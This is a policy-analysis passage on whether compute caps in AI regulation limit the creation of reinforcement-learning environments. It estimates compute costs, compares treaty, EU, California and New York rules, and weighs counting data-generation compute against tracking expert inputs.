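If good environments need experts' time, access to working software or records of how people use it, a cap on compute doesn't limit a developer's ability to make these environments. A developer that has reached the cap could still hire more experts or buy access to another company's systems. If human work can easily replace compute, the cap would encourage the developer to do so.

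If compute and human work are complements, the cap would reduce demand for human work, because the developer would have less compute to train on it. With $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP left for training, a developer could train once on about 146,000 tasks, whoever wrote them. At \$200 to \$2,000 each, they would cost about \$29 million to \$290 million. Beyond that number, buying more tasks would help only if they were better than the ones they replaced, so the cap would push spending towards quality.

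### How a cap could still limit environments indirectly

Training on tasks usually takes more compute than creating them. In the main estimate, one round of training uses 13 times as much compute as writing the tasks and 2.6 times as much as writing and screening combined. If the developer used each task five times, as Mechanize projected, training would take $10^{24}$ FLOP, 64 times as much as writing. A developer might have millions of environments but too little compute to train on most of them.

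The proposed treaty's post-training limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP would allow one round of training on about 49,000 of the 100,000 tasks, even if creating all of them had used none of the allowance. A threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP would allow several million tasks.

This limit is weaker if better tasks reduce how much training a model needs. A developer could also use fewer rollouts, a model with fewer active parameters, or imitation in place of reinforcement learning. With 64 screening rollouts for each of ten candidates, the ratio reverses, and creation takes more than twice as much compute as training.

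A cap on compute could also limit how capable the model that writes the environments can be. The choice of that model matters, as Wang and colleagues found when they replaced GPT-5 with a weaker one. If a treaty banned larger training runs, developers would have to write environments with models trained below the limit or before the ban. The rules in the EU, California and New York don't create this barrier, because developers can still train a stronger model if they accept the duties that come with it.

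Even under a ban, writers could keep improving. Erben and colleagues note that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, so a fixed limit allows more capable models over time. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature also warns that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

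### Writing early, in many places, and reusing the results

Developers could weaken both indirect limits by using today's best models to write a large stock of environments before a ban took effect. If the ban covered only new training runs, they could also keep using those models afterwards. Models whose weights are already public would be especially hard to withdraw.

The work also doesn't need a large data centre. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second. At 20% of that rate, creating the 100,000 tasks would take about 4,600 chip-days, or 46 days on 100 chips. Ten sites with ten chips each could do the same work, because each task can be written independently. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters capable of more than $10^{20}$ operations a second, which is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. That is a thousand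 times as many as in this example, so regulators would have to monitor much smaller groups of chips to detect this work.

Reuse spreads the compute over many models. If ten models trained on the same tasks, the $8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP would come to $8 \times 10^{21}$ for each. But the EU guidelines, as written, appear to count the full amount for a private dataset toward the total of every model trained on it, even though the developer generated the dataset only once.

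But a stock of environments loses value as models outgrow the tasks and the real systems behind them change. A developer can prevent some of this loss by writing tasks at many levels of difficulty and remeasuring pass rates for each new model. Remeasuring with eight rollouts on each of the 100,000 kept tasks would take only $6.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, but it wouldn't help if every task in the stock had become too easy or if the real system had changed.

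Preparing early therefore helps most if a fixed collection of tasks works about as well as tasks adapted to the model during training. If the best tasks come from a proposer that keeps adapting to the solver, the developer has to generate them during training. Both the EU's rule and the rule Erben and colleagues propose would then count much of the compute used to generate them.

### Leaving caps alone, counting generation or tracking experts

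The case for leaving caps as they are is that a developer has to train on environments whatever their source, and training is the larger and more visible use of compute. A frontier model will probably pass a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP on its initial training alone, so counting the compute used to create tasks wouldn't change its status. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. Leaving out task creation also keeps the rule simpler, which makes it easier for developers to follow and for regulators to check.

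This argument is strongest for triggers, because a ban gives every developer a reason to use the full allowance, which makes compute the law doesn't count more valuable. The argument also depends on training continuing to use more compute than producing the data, and either heavy screening or search distillation could change that.

Those who want to count the compute used to generate training data can point out that the EU already does. Leaving it out would reward developers for shifting work from training to data generation, and the exempt share of total compute could become very large, as it would have been for AlphaGo Zero. Counting it would also protect against underestimating how much compute generation takes. If the amount turned out to be tiny, including it would rarely affect a developer's legal position.

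Erben and colleagues raise practical objections. A developer might keep one generated example in ten or one in a hundred, so regulators can't tell from a dataset's size how much compute went into generating it. The data may be used for several models, and may come from another company's model that runs on hardware the developer can't inspect. Records of chip use can capture all the computation on the developer's own hardware, but they don't show what each part of it was for. The records also don't cover environments bought from a vendor, unless the vendor supplies its own.

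Erben and colleagues count generation only when it depends on the current state of the model in training. This rule is hard to apply to *SPADE*, whose designer adapts each environment to the current agent but produces a program that other agents could also use. Counting by when the generation happens would settle such cases, but it would encourage developers to do more of it before training.

Tracking human inputs makes the most sense if those inputs determine data quality. Regulators could ask developers to report what they spend on experts and environments, which occupations the tasks cover, and which companies give their agents access to working software. Some of this would fit into existing law. The AI Act already requires a public summary of the content used for training, and its criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk include the quality or size of the dataset.

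Such reports would be harder to interpret than a count of FLOP. One excellent task might be worth more than a thousand poor ones, and Barber and Denain found that laboratories were moving more of the work in-house, where there are no sales contracts to count. Most of what experts teach agents is ordinary and useful, such as how to file an expense report, so a limit on expert hours would restrict a lot of harmless work. Regulators could still use the reports to see whether spending on people was growing faster than spending on compute. If it was, a cap on FLOP would not limit an input that developers increasingly valued.
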